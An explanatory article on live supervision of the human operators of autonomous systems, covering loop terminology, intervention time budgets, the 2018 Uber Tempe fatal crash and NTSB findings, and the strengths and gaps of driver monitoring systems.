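# Supervising the human operators of autonomous systems while they work

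## What does it mean to supervise the operator and not only the machine?

Many machines now work with little moment-to-moment direction. A car steers itself along a test route, a drone flies a programmed path, and an AI agent (software that carries out a task in many steps) edits files and sends messages on a user's behalf. Most of these machines still have an operator, a person who watches or directs the machine and can step in when it sometimes gets things wrong. Safety drivers, drone pilots, control-room staff and the people who click "approve" before an agent acts are all operators. Operators also make mistakes. They look at their phones, fall behind when too much happens at once, and come to trust the machine more than they should. Some also break the rules.

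Supervising the operator means that while the operator watches the machine, a person or an automated system watches the operator. A person in this role is called a supervisor and has the authority to correct the operator. Sensors and software can also fill the role by estimating whether the operator is attentive and fit to work. Engineers call this an operator monitoring system, or driver monitoring in cars. Live supervision happens during the task, early enough to change the outcome, whereas after-the-fact review happens later, such as when someone reads the logs the following week.

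Supervising the operator means checking whether that person would have caught a wrong output, in addition to checking whether the machine's output was right. Correct output doesn't establish this, because an operator who sleeps through a shift in which the machine makes no mistakes still leaves a spotless record of results.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the operator's position come largely from the debate about autonomous weapons. Scharre, in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, sorts machines by how much they do without a person. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a function, then stops and waits for human input. With a human on the loop, the machine keeps running by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, it keeps running and nobody can intervene.

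Scharre, who helped shape Pentagon policy on these weapons, gives examples of each. A pilot who picks the aircraft that a homing missile will chase is in the loop for the choice of target. The crews of the American Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems are on the loop in certain wartime modes, where the system fires at incoming threats unless the crew shuts it down. The user of the Israeli Harpy is out of the loop, because after launch the weapon searches a wide area for radars and dives into any that match its criteria. More recently, Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports a Ukrainian developer's June 2026 claim that drones lost their communications link and then found and attacked targets on their own.

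These definitions concern what the operator is able to do. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes one in which the operator of an on-the-loop weapon "can override the robots' actions", and the US directive on autonomous weapons, as the Future of Life Institute quotes it, describes human-supervised weapons as designed so that operators can "intervene and terminate engagements". The definitions don't cover whether the operator is awake or will see a problem in time. Scharre acknowledges that a crew on the loop, his own middle category, may not know that the system is malfunctioning until it has already fired at something it should not have.

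Some people in the field would drop the vocabulary. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, points out that the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in it. He argues that loop language falsely implies continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons lack, and prefers to speak of human judgment over the use of force. He has a point about ambiguity. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics and AI, gives the example of the American AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that steers itself to its target after launch. The pilot is in the loop if the loop covers the decision to fire, and out of it if the loop covers only the missile's flight. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, reports that people still don't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The terms seem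 usable so long as one names the decision they refer to.

What a supervisor can watch depends on the operator's position. An operator in the loop makes a series of decisions, and the supervisor can review each one. An operator on the loop usually does nothing, because that is the right response when the machine works, so the supervisor has to judge the operator's attention rather than actions. Once the operator is out of the loop, the supervisor has nothing left to correct. The operator's position can change within a single engagement, as in Horowitz's example of the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles. An operator normally controls it directly but can switch it to an automatic mode when threats come too fast. The decision to switch modes most deserves the supervisor's attention.

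### Why one watcher may not be enough

The case against relying on a lone operator goes back to industrial process control. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a designer who thinks people are unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, plus the job of monitoring the rest.

Monitoring an autonomous system weakens the abilities an operator needs to take over from it. Manual skill fades without use, so a once-expert operator who has spent months monitoring may be clumsy when taking over, and by then something is already wrong. The operator also knows less about the current situation. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas an operator who has only been monitoring and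 must act quickly has minimal information. Citing vigilance experiments, she also held that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. I would not apply that figure to every job.

A driver's view changes far more than a quiet display does, so half an hour is at best a rough guide outside the control room.

Alarms and mandatory written logs don't guarantee that operators pay attention. Somebody still has to notice when an alarm fails, and operators whose managers make them keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

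Automation complacency is the drop in an operator's checking when a machine is usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Both reduce situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is going on around the task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, whose users face repeated requests for permission, develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. It is a position paper that relies mostly on older findings about automation, and much of its evidence on agents comes from early studies and users' own accounts.

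In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) list four things that a person overseeing a system needs: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. A supervisor can help when some of these are missing. They can rouse a distracted operator, who has lost control over their own actions, and brief an overloaded one, who lacks knowledge. An operator who is knowingly breaking the rules has the wrong intentions and may need to be replaced immediately. But supervising the operator can't make up for a stop button that doesn't work, because the operator then lacks the power to change what happens.

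Bainbridge saw that neither an operator nor a supervisor called in to help can take over without having kept up the relevant knowledge and skill. Vigilance fails when almost nothing happens, but a supervisor may have more to notice than an operator does, because people's attention probably lapses far more often than a good machine breaks down.

### Before, during and after the task

Organisations can control operators at three times. Before the task, they choose and train the operators, write the rules and set the length of shifts. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating operators and training them to recognise their own fatigue. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. She also recognised that no procedure covers every event and no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of.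 Operators can also break rules they know, as the safety driver of a self-driving test car did by picking up a phone before the car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

Review, retraining, discipline and sometimes prosecution come after the task. They can change how an operator works on the next shift, and the prospect of them may affect the current one, but they come too late for anyone already harmed. Live supervision takes place while the task is under way.

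Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide the work differently, by the kind of check and not by the clock. Their framework, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar, has a task layer and an oversight layer. The task layer holds the work itself, the AI system, the people who do the work with it and the organisation's rules. The oversight layer holds whoever monitors all this and can intervene, and the authors split it further:

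- Real-time oversight halts, changes or overrides single outputs before they do harm.
- Systemic oversight looks for patterns, often over days or weeks, and then changes the system, the task or the people.
- Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts.

An operator can belong to both the task layer and the real-time oversight layer. A radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool is in the task layer, and when she overrides one of its outputs she is also doing real-time oversight. Gaube and colleagues allow for this, since their layers contain roles and one person can hold several. Whoever watches the operator live therefore belongs in the real-time layer too, one step further from the task.

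In their air traffic control example, the real-time layer monitors "both ATC systems and controllers". Supervisors follow the load on each sector of airspace on a dashboard, and they merge quiet sectors or split busy ones. They can therefore respond to a controller's workload as it changes, without waiting for a mistake. The other layers mostly reach the controller more slowly. Systemic oversight can lead to a change in training. Compliance staff can suspend individuals, though the authors count restricting a user's access among the steps they can take in real time. The authors also warn that oversight may fail because controller and supervisor are unclear about who is responsible for what.

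The evidence for the framework is modest. The authors filled in their template for four fields and found that doing so exposed gaps, such as two overseers in a hiring process who might each leave a problem to the other. They did not measure whether adding layers reduces harm.

### The time budget

Live supervision works against a clock. The time budget is the time between the first detectable sign of an operator's failure and the harm. Supervision can prevent the harm only if

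*t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(send) + *t*(act) < time budget.

The first two terms belong to the supervisor and the third to the communications link. The last covers the operator's response and whatever the machine needs to stop. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) organises its account of human operators around the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop from military theory. When a supervisor corrects an operator by message, the supervisor has to complete this loop, and then the operator who has just failed has to complete it too.

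Suppose a drone flies a survey route at 10 metres per second. The software proposes a new leg, and the operator approves it within a second, without opening the map. The leg crosses a crowded field 1,200 metres ahead, which leaves 120 seconds to stop the drone. The supervisor notices the one-second approval after 20 seconds, takes 25 to check the map and needs 10 to get a message through. The operator reads it and halts the drone in 15. This takes 70 seconds in total, so the drone stops about 500 metres short of the field.

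Suppose a test car is travelling at 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres an hour. The operator glances down at a phone just as a pedestrian starts to cross 90 metres ahead, and the car does not react. It will reach the pedestrian in 6 seconds. A cabin camera flags the glance after 2 seconds, a remote supervisor takes 3 seconds to look at the alert and decide, and the voice link adds half a second. The operator then needs 2.5 seconds to look up, understand and brake. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car stops in about 16 metres, so braking must begin at least 1.1 seconds before the car would otherwise reach the pedestrian. Together these steps require 9.1 seconds, so the car hits the pedestrian.

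| Step (seconds) | Drone, supervisor | Car, remote supervisor | Car, alarm in the cabin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Decide | 25 | 3 | 0 |
| Send | 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Act and stop | 15 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Total | 70 | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| Time budget | 120 | 6 | 6 |

The last column shows what happens if the camera sounds an alarm in the cabin directly. The car stops with 0.4 seconds to spare, which is too thin a margin to rely on, but waiting for the supervisor's judgement would take too long. Gaube and colleagues distinguish interventions fixed in advance from those that overseers work out on the spot, and fixing them in advance is one way to shorten the decision. Bainbridge went further. She wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within a few seconds, and where that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should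 not be built.

A supervisor with a stop control could also halt the machine without going through the operator. That saves time, but the supervisor has even less awareness of the situation than the operator.

### Moments and states

The car example leaves the supervisor so little time because the failure and the hazard begin together. If the operator had instead been on the phone for 40 seconds before the pedestrian would have been hit, the same remote supervisor, with the same 9.1-second chain, would have had about half a minute to spare.

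A supervisor can watch for a single wrong act by the operator, such as a bad approval or a missed warning, or for a lasting state that makes wrong acts likely, such as drowsiness, phone use or routine approval. Once a wrong act happens, the supervisor may have only seconds to respond. Signs of a lasting state can appear minutes before any hazard exists, which gives a slow human supervisor a realistic chance to intervene.

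A supervisor who acts on an operator's state, such as drowsiness, cannot be sure it would have led to harm. Most drowsy minutes end without a crash, so the supervisor will interrupt a good deal of work that would have ended safely. States are also harder to see than behavior. A supervisor can see a phone in an operator's hand but has to infer complacency. Wang and Pinto list workload, trust, boredom and vigilance among an operator's hidden states, which researchers understand qualitatively but find difficult to define precisely or measure directly.

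A supervisor could in principle check each approval of an AI agent's action before the agent acts. Approval fatigue, however, is a state that a supervisor can detect only across a run of decisions, because a careful operator also approves quickly when a request is plainly harmless. A supervisor can measure review quality only the same way, for instance by the share of deliberately planted errors that the operator catches.

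## Why is reviewing the records after an incident not enough?

A review after an incident comes too late for anyone already hurt, and it protects others only if someone looks at the records regularly. Both limits applied on the night of March 18, 2018, when a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car belonged to the Advanced Technologies Group of Uber, the ride-hailing company, and had one operator on board. A cabin camera filmed the operator for the whole trip, but nobody was watching.

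The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB had the car's sensor logs, the cabin video and the operator's streaming records.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, on a road with a limit of 45 mph (72 km/h). Set side by side, the car's log and the cabin video give this sequence:

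| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Software driving normally | Looks down toward the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the lane; software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
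| 1.2 | Bicycle fully in the car's path; braking suppressed for one second, with no alert | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Software disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's lane.

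Uber had capped the software's braking at 7 metres per second squared. When a hazard called for harder braking, the software held off braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres, and it expected the operator to take over if the danger was real. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the car as alerting the driver during that second. According to the log in the board's final report, the alert sounded at the end of that second, a fifth of a second before impact. By then the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, and Uber had programmed the car to respond to that situation with only an alert and a gradual slowdown.

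An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash. Four days later, police drove the same car slowly at night toward an officer standing at the site in dark clothes with a bicycle. The driver could see her from 194 metres away. In the crash, the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from the point of collision. According to the NTSB, the car would have stopped in time if the operator had braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve.

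### What the cabin camera recorded

The car spent almost 39 minutes on public roads and was moving for 31.5 of them. While it moved, the operator spent nearly 11 minutes, or 34 percent of the time, looking down toward the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, in which a car at the speed limit travels more than 500 metres. It came 23.5 minutes before the crash, on the same section of road. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds.

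The streaming service's records show that the operator's account was playing a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet that operators use to log events. The tablet's data show that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. The camera had filmed her in the garage taking a phone from her backpack and placing it at the bottom of the console, out of view.

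The video therefore shows where she was looking but not what was on the phone's screen. The board combined the video with the streaming records to conclude that the phone distracted her, which is a strong inference. A supervisor watching live would have had only the video.

### The supervision that existed

Uber's Tempe centre did have supervisors: 16 for its 254 operators and 40 test cars, or about one for every 16 operators. Company rules banned phones at the wheel and required operators to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake. True Story Award's *I'm the Operator* mentions a poster in the garage of a driver staring at a phone, with the warning "It Can Wait."

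Enforcement was much weaker. Managers were supposed to spot-check video from the cabin cameras at random, but the company conceded that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. It could not tell the board how many checks it had done, because it recorded them only when there was a problem to report. Over the same period, it regularly reviewed footage from the eleven cameras that served the driving software. Operators who took control from the software had to pull over or finish the route before reporting it to a supervisor.

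Between April 2017 and February 2018, the checks identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and gave nine remedial training, although its disciplinary scheme listed phone use at the wheel among the offences that led to dismissal. These 18 cases do not show how common phone use was, because nobody knows how many operators the managers checked, and checks that start from a colleague's report miss anyone who was not reported.

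The operator in the Tempe crash was in that position. No colleague had reported her, and the board found no evidence that anyone had examined video of her before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had no reprimands. Uber had rewarded her for her overall performance in the last quarter of 2017, judged on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, but none of this showed that she watched the road.

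The board thought that regular review could have uncovered phone use and helped the company coach operators whose attention was slipping. That is a fair argument for reviewing records afterward, though Uber did little of it. Reviewing earlier trips might have caught this operator if she had used her phone on them. If March 18 was the first time, even a check the next morning would have come too late to prevent the crash.

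### From two operators to one

When this operator started training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. The other, called an event tagger, sat in the front passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual. In September and October 2017 the company merged the two jobs, and from October 25 this operator trained to work alone.

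Uber gave two reasons for cutting from two people per car to one. A new dashboard tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person to do both jobs, and the company could put more cars on the road with one person in each. According to FreightWaves' *Should Uber get out of Waymo's way*, the company claimed in 2018 that the cut affected only data-gathering, not safety.

The NTSB disagreed, saying the second person had also helped spot hazards and reminded the first of what the job required. Merging the jobs also added to the work of the remaining operator, who now occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet. How much a second person catches is a question for experiments on paired watchers, but the change at Tempe had another effect that the board did not spell out. Uber's spot-checks depended mostly on reports, and the company encouraged operators to report colleagues who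 broke the rules. The person best placed to report an operator's phone use was the one in the next seat. Once that seat was empty, only the cabin camera recorded what the operator did, and managers seldom looked at its video without a report.

Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, saw complacency in the company as well as the driver. In a separate statement, he wrote that Uber had dropped the observer because everything was going so well. He added that nobody was monitoring the cameras to check whether operators obeyed the phone rule.

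### When someone could have stepped in

The time available to prevent the Tempe crash depends on which sign of failure one counts from. The operator's final look down began six seconds before impact. The remote supervisor in the earlier worked example needed about nine seconds to stop the car after a glance was flagged, so nobody outside the car could have saved Herzberg once that look began. An alarm in the cabin might have saved her, but with little time to spare. If it had sounded two seconds into the look, the operator would have had about two more seconds to look up, find Herzberg in the dark and brake fully.

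The earlier signs left plenty of time to intervene. The video shows the operator apparently looking at and handling something in the console several times before the car reached a public road. After the 26.5-second look, 23.5 minutes remained. A supervisor who saw that look would have had time both to phone the car's company handset and to order the car back to the garage.

Periodic checks could have been enough. In the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down about once every eight seconds, so a 30-second check during that time would have shown about four glances. If supervisors had watched each cabin for 30 seconds every ten minutes, two people working full-time could have covered all 40 cars. They would have checked this operator three or four times before the crash.

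That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because two people who only watch cabins will lose concentration too. The tablet sat just above the phone, so a supervisor who saw an operator glance toward the console would have had to call and ask which one the operator was looking at. The board mentions only Uber's ability to check operators retroactively, and live checks would have needed a video link from each car. Still, an unnecessary call would have taken only a minute of an operator's time.

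### The findings and the reforms

The board determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Contributing factors at Uber were inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate mechanisms for dealing with automation complacency, all of which the board traced to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of testing.

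Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on December 20, 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It had changed the supervision of operators in several ways by then:

- Each car again carried two people. The one in the passenger seat logged events and acted as a second monitor of the road.
- A new camera system tracked the driver's attention. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a chime sounded in the car and a report went to a supervisor, who examined the video and decided whether to act.
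- Drivers could spend at most four hours of a shift behind the wheel, with a compulsory break after two. The old limit was ten hours.
- Operators signed the phone and disciplinary rules as separate documents.
- Any employee could report a safety concern and request a halt to testing.

The second person and the chime can act while the car is moving. A supervisor who opens the report within a minute can still call the car, but opening it at the end of the shift is after-the-fact review with the relevant moments already marked. Uber told investigators that it used the system as a coaching tool, which sounds closer to end-of-shift review. On the night of the crash, a chime set at three seconds would have sounded seven times in the last three minutes, and seven reports in a row are hard to mistake for a check of the tablet. The chime would have missed the other 16 glances, though, so an operator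 determined to keep watching could probably learn to keep each look short.

The board concluded only that the second operator and the monitoring system began to address the failures of oversight. It had no figures on whether operators looked away less often after these changes.

Regulators responded unevenly to the Tempe crash. Pennsylvania's transport department published testing guidance in July 2018, and its officials said the crash had significantly influenced the guidance. It asks for a second operator in the front seat, or enhanced training for a single one, when a company tests above 25 mph. Arizona suspended Uber's testing but had set no new requirements for other companies by the time of the NTSB's report in late 2019. According to IEEE Spectrum, the state's oversight committee for self-driving cars had met only twice. In December 2019, the NTSB (2019) sent letters urging Arizona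 to require a plan for managing operator inattentiveness from anyone who wants to test. It also asked the federal road safety regulator to judge whether companies' safety plans include adequate monitoring of operators.

### The prosecution

The criminal case took much longer than the reforms. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber in March 2019 and charged the operator with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Ronn Torossian's *Uber 2018 Tempe autonomous vehicle crash*. On July 28, 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, and that she had told police Herzberg "came out of nowhere". The original charge carried at least a year in prison, according to KTNV's *Backup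 driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*, and under the plea deal the conviction becomes a misdemeanor if she completes her probation.

A prosecution can deter operators only if they think about it while they work, and this case gives little reason to expect that they do. Uber had already dismissed nine people for breaking the phone rule, yet the threat of losing her job had not kept this operator off her phone. A criminal charge that depends on a crash must have seemed even more remote.

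### Did the design leave too much to one person?

The website Visual Expert objects that the NTSB's verdict blames the operator for failing at a task that hardly anyone can do. It points out that the NTSB itself agrees that people are very poor at monitoring reliable automation, so it calls it "highly surprising" that the NTSB named the operator's failure as the probable cause and the company's failures only as contributing factors.

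This is a strong criticism of the design. The Volvo had factory-fitted automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radars might interfere and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran that test itself and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham, a British research centre, staged the crash on a closed track with a dummy, and the standard car avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. The problem was solvable, because when Uber resumed testing, it had changed the radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.

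An alert when the car began suppressing braking might not have helped, because it would have come only 1.2 seconds before impact. About 19 minutes earlier, the operator had needed three seconds to take over after the car announced that the software was disengaging.

The objection is weaker as an account of what the operator did. Research on vigilance describes people who try to watch and gradually fail, but this operator had a television show playing before the car left the garage, in breach of a rule she had learned in training. The NTSB called her 26.5-second look a clear example of deliberate distraction, and her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The two descriptions are compatible, since a driver who has completed a route 73 times may well conclude that a show is harmless. The board's "probable cause" is not a legal verdict, because by law its investigations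 do not assign blame, and the contributing factors it listed show that it did not think the operator was the whole explanation.

The 18 phone violations are the strongest evidence against Uber. By February 2018 the company knew from its few checks that operators used phones at the wheel, and it had just moved to a design that relied mainly on a single operator in an emergency. It had good reason to expect another case.

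Better automatic braking would have protected Herzberg more reliably, because it does not depend on anyone's attention. But the car would still have needed an operator, since companies test on public roads partly to find the situations their software cannot yet handle. Until they have found them, somebody in the car has to watch.

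## What can instruments tell about an operator's attention?

Many ordinary cars now have gaze-tracking cameras like those Uber installed after the Tempe crash, because partial automation puts their drivers in much the same position as Uber's test drivers. Under partial automation, which engineers call Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and takes over when the software errs. Nobody supervises that driver, so carmakers use a driver monitoring system instead.

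No sensor measures attention directly, so monitoring systems measure something that usually goes with it, such as a hand on the wheel or eyes on the road. A rule then classifies the driver as attentive or distracted, and a "distracted" result triggers a warning. Errors at any of these steps can let a distracted driver go unwarned or trigger a warning for an attentive one.

### From the steering wheel to the lockout

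The older method monitors the steering wheel with a sensor that detects either touch or torque, the slight twisting force of a resting hand. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (2019), a survey of systems on sale around 2017, found that carmakers mostly inferred attention from steering, and that only General Motors pointed a camera at the driver. Torque is weak evidence of attention, since a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone, and a weight hung on the rim can produce the same signal as a hand.

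A camera gives more direct evidence. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the one in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, whose hands-free system Ford calls BlueCruise. The camera sits on top of the steering column and follows the driver's head and eyes. Software estimates which zone the driver is looking at, such as the windscreen, the instrument cluster, the central touchscreen or a footwell. Ford counts drivers as attentive only when they are looking at the windscreen.

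Under the rule, a driver counts as distracted after looking away from the road for more than five seconds without a break. Any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds restarts the clock.

At 75 mph (120 km/h), the car covers about 167 metres before the first warning, and the warnings then escalate. A driver looking at the instrument cluster gets a message there, then a chime three seconds later. A driver looking anywhere else off the road gets both at once. If the driver still doesn't look back at the road, the car adds a continuous sound and an alert that the driver can feel. Finally, it brakes to about 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it can't detect the lane lines. This last step is for a driver who doesn't respond to the warnings, such as one who has passed out.

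Some systems also lock the driver out. According to the survey, owners' videos of Teslas from around 2017 showed the car slowing 30 seconds after the first warning and disabling automatic steering for the rest of the drive. Unlike the other steps, lockout penalizes the driver for ignoring the monitor. It also makes the driver steer again, which is probably the surest way to return their attention to the road.

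### Two crashes that the monitor missed

On the evening of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph in hands-free mode hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, and killed the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked. The Ford's driver had been following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds he looked at the touchscreen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, and after each glance he looked at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds.

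He therefore looked at the road for only one of those five seconds, in glances too short for him to recognise a stationary car. The monitor classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, because every glance at the road reset its timer. It had warned him 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before. The NTSB calculated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

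The second warning probably made him look up, since the system didn't escalate. Three seconds later he was dividing his time between the road and the screen in a way that satisfied the rule. Nothing suggests he was trying to fool the monitor. He only had to glance up now and then, as people do when they read at the wheel.

Eight days later, at about 3:15 a.m., another Mach-E hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia, killing their drivers. The Mach-E's driver was impaired by alcohol and driving 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The monitor recorded her as looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact. A still image from two seconds before impact shows her upright, eyes open, with her thumb wrapped around a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel.

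Investigators thought the object was probably a phone, so they put a volunteer in an identical car in the same posture. When he looked at a phone held upright or sideways at the top of the wheel, the system always classified his gaze as "Front Windshield". It correctly classified looks at points just below the windscreen as off the road. The system measured the direction of his gaze quite well but could not detect that he was looking at a phone half a metre away, because the camera faced him and did not capture the space between the wheel and the windscreen.

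Ford did not design the monitor to detect drowsiness or impairment. The Mach-E has a separate system that checks the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, but it doesn't work while the automation is steering.

The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to distracted drivers who relied too much on the automation, with impairment as a further cause in Philadelphia. It recommended that Ford make its monitors count short looks away over a longer period and tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight. Ford told CNN, in a report carried by KTVZ, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is fair, but the monitor failed while working as designed, so the lack of defects doesn't help Ford much.

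Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, already has a better rule. It expects a warning when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. This closes the gap exposed by the San Antonio crash, though it might not have prevented the crash. If the driver looked at the road for two seconds between his two warnings, the count would have restarted, and the next warning might have come too late or not at all.

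### Do warnings change what drivers do?

Several studies that the NTSB cites found that drivers with partial automation do more things other than driving, and look away from the road for longer, than drivers without it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, reports in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* that two of its own studies found drivers were not always attentive despite monitoring and reminders. Drivers might have done worse without warnings, so neither finding shows that warnings are useless. Researchers have to vary the warnings to learn what they add.

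Pradhan, Crossman and Sypniewski, in *Improving Driver Engagement During L2 Automation*, compared two ways of monitoring drivers in a simulator. Seven people each made two 15-minute motorway drives with partial automation while doing small tasks on an iPad, such as watching short videos. In one drive, a conventional monitor flashed a light after seven seconds of inattention and escalated at five-second intervals. In the other, the car described upcoming situations on a display in front of the driver and warned anyone who had gone 30 seconds without looking at the road for at least three seconds in a row. An experimenter watching the drivers triggered the alerts by hand.

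With the second system, drivers looked away from the road for more of the automated driving time, 60 percent versus 52. But in the seconds before they had to take over, they looked at the road 77 percent of the time, versus 58, and they rated their awareness of the situations higher, at 6.5 out of 7 versus 4.8. The warnings seemed to shape where people looked. The design of the rule also mattered, since a driver who looked up for three seconds in every 30 could use the iPad for the other 27.

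This was a small pilot, as the paper acknowledges. The analysis also treated each person's many answers as separate data points, which makes the results look more statistically certain than a sample of seven people allows. A fuller test would ask drivers what was on the road, because people who have just heard a description of a junction may well feel aware of it without having checked it.

The 2019 survey describes another simulator experiment, which compared two ways of returning control to the driver. In one, the car handed over control at fixed intervals. In the other, it did so when the driver had looked away for too long. Drivers controlled the car better with the fixed schedule, perhaps because they could prepare for it, whereas an intervention triggered by inattention comes when the operator is least ready.

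Some drivers deliberately cheat the monitor. The Russian-language article *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (2026) relays an NBC investigation that found at least 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or otherwise distracted while the car drove, 17 of them published in 2026. Some wore sunglasses to hide their eyes from the cabin camera, and others covered it with a doll's head or a photograph of themselves. One Californian who admitted sleeping at the wheel explained that the system had got better, a clear example of automation complacency. Because people chose to post these videos, they can't show how common such behavior is, but they do show that the tricks are simple.

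IIHS rates the safeguards in partial driving automation systems. For a good rating, a system must monitor both gaze and hand position, warn with sight and sound, and stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. Of the 14 systems IIHS has rated, from model years 2021 to 2024, one was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. On driver monitoring alone, two were acceptable, four marginal and eight poor. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, Alexandra Mueller, the scientist who led the programme, said that many cars don't adequately check whether the driver is looking at the road, and that many reminders come too late or are too weak.

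The two systems with acceptable driver monitoring were both Ford's, in the Mach-E, and their attention reminders were rated good. The Mach-E's overall rating was still poor, partly because the driver can switch off automatic emergency braking. The Mach-E was the model in both fatal crashes, so the model involved had the best-rated driver monitoring of the group. The ratings are useful for comparing designs, but a driver evidently still has plenty of opportunity to look at something else in a car that scores well on monitoring.

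### Heart rate and brain signals

Researchers have also looked for signs of attention in heart and brain activity, especially in pilots and drone operators. Heart rate tends to rise with effort and stress, while the variation in time between beats tends to fall. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Slower rhythms, called theta and alpha, tend to strengthen as a person grows drowsy, and faster beta rhythms are associated with alertness.

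In the 1990s, Alan Pope and colleagues at NASA divided beta brain-wave activity by the sum of alpha and theta activity, and used the result as an index of engagement to decide when a person should take a simulated task back from the automation. In a 2007 study using a simulated drone task, Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell of the US Air Force's research laboratory trained software to recognise high mental workload from each operator's physiological signals, then made the task easier whenever workload was high. Operators improved more than when help came at random moments, so the signals evidently carried information about when help was needed.

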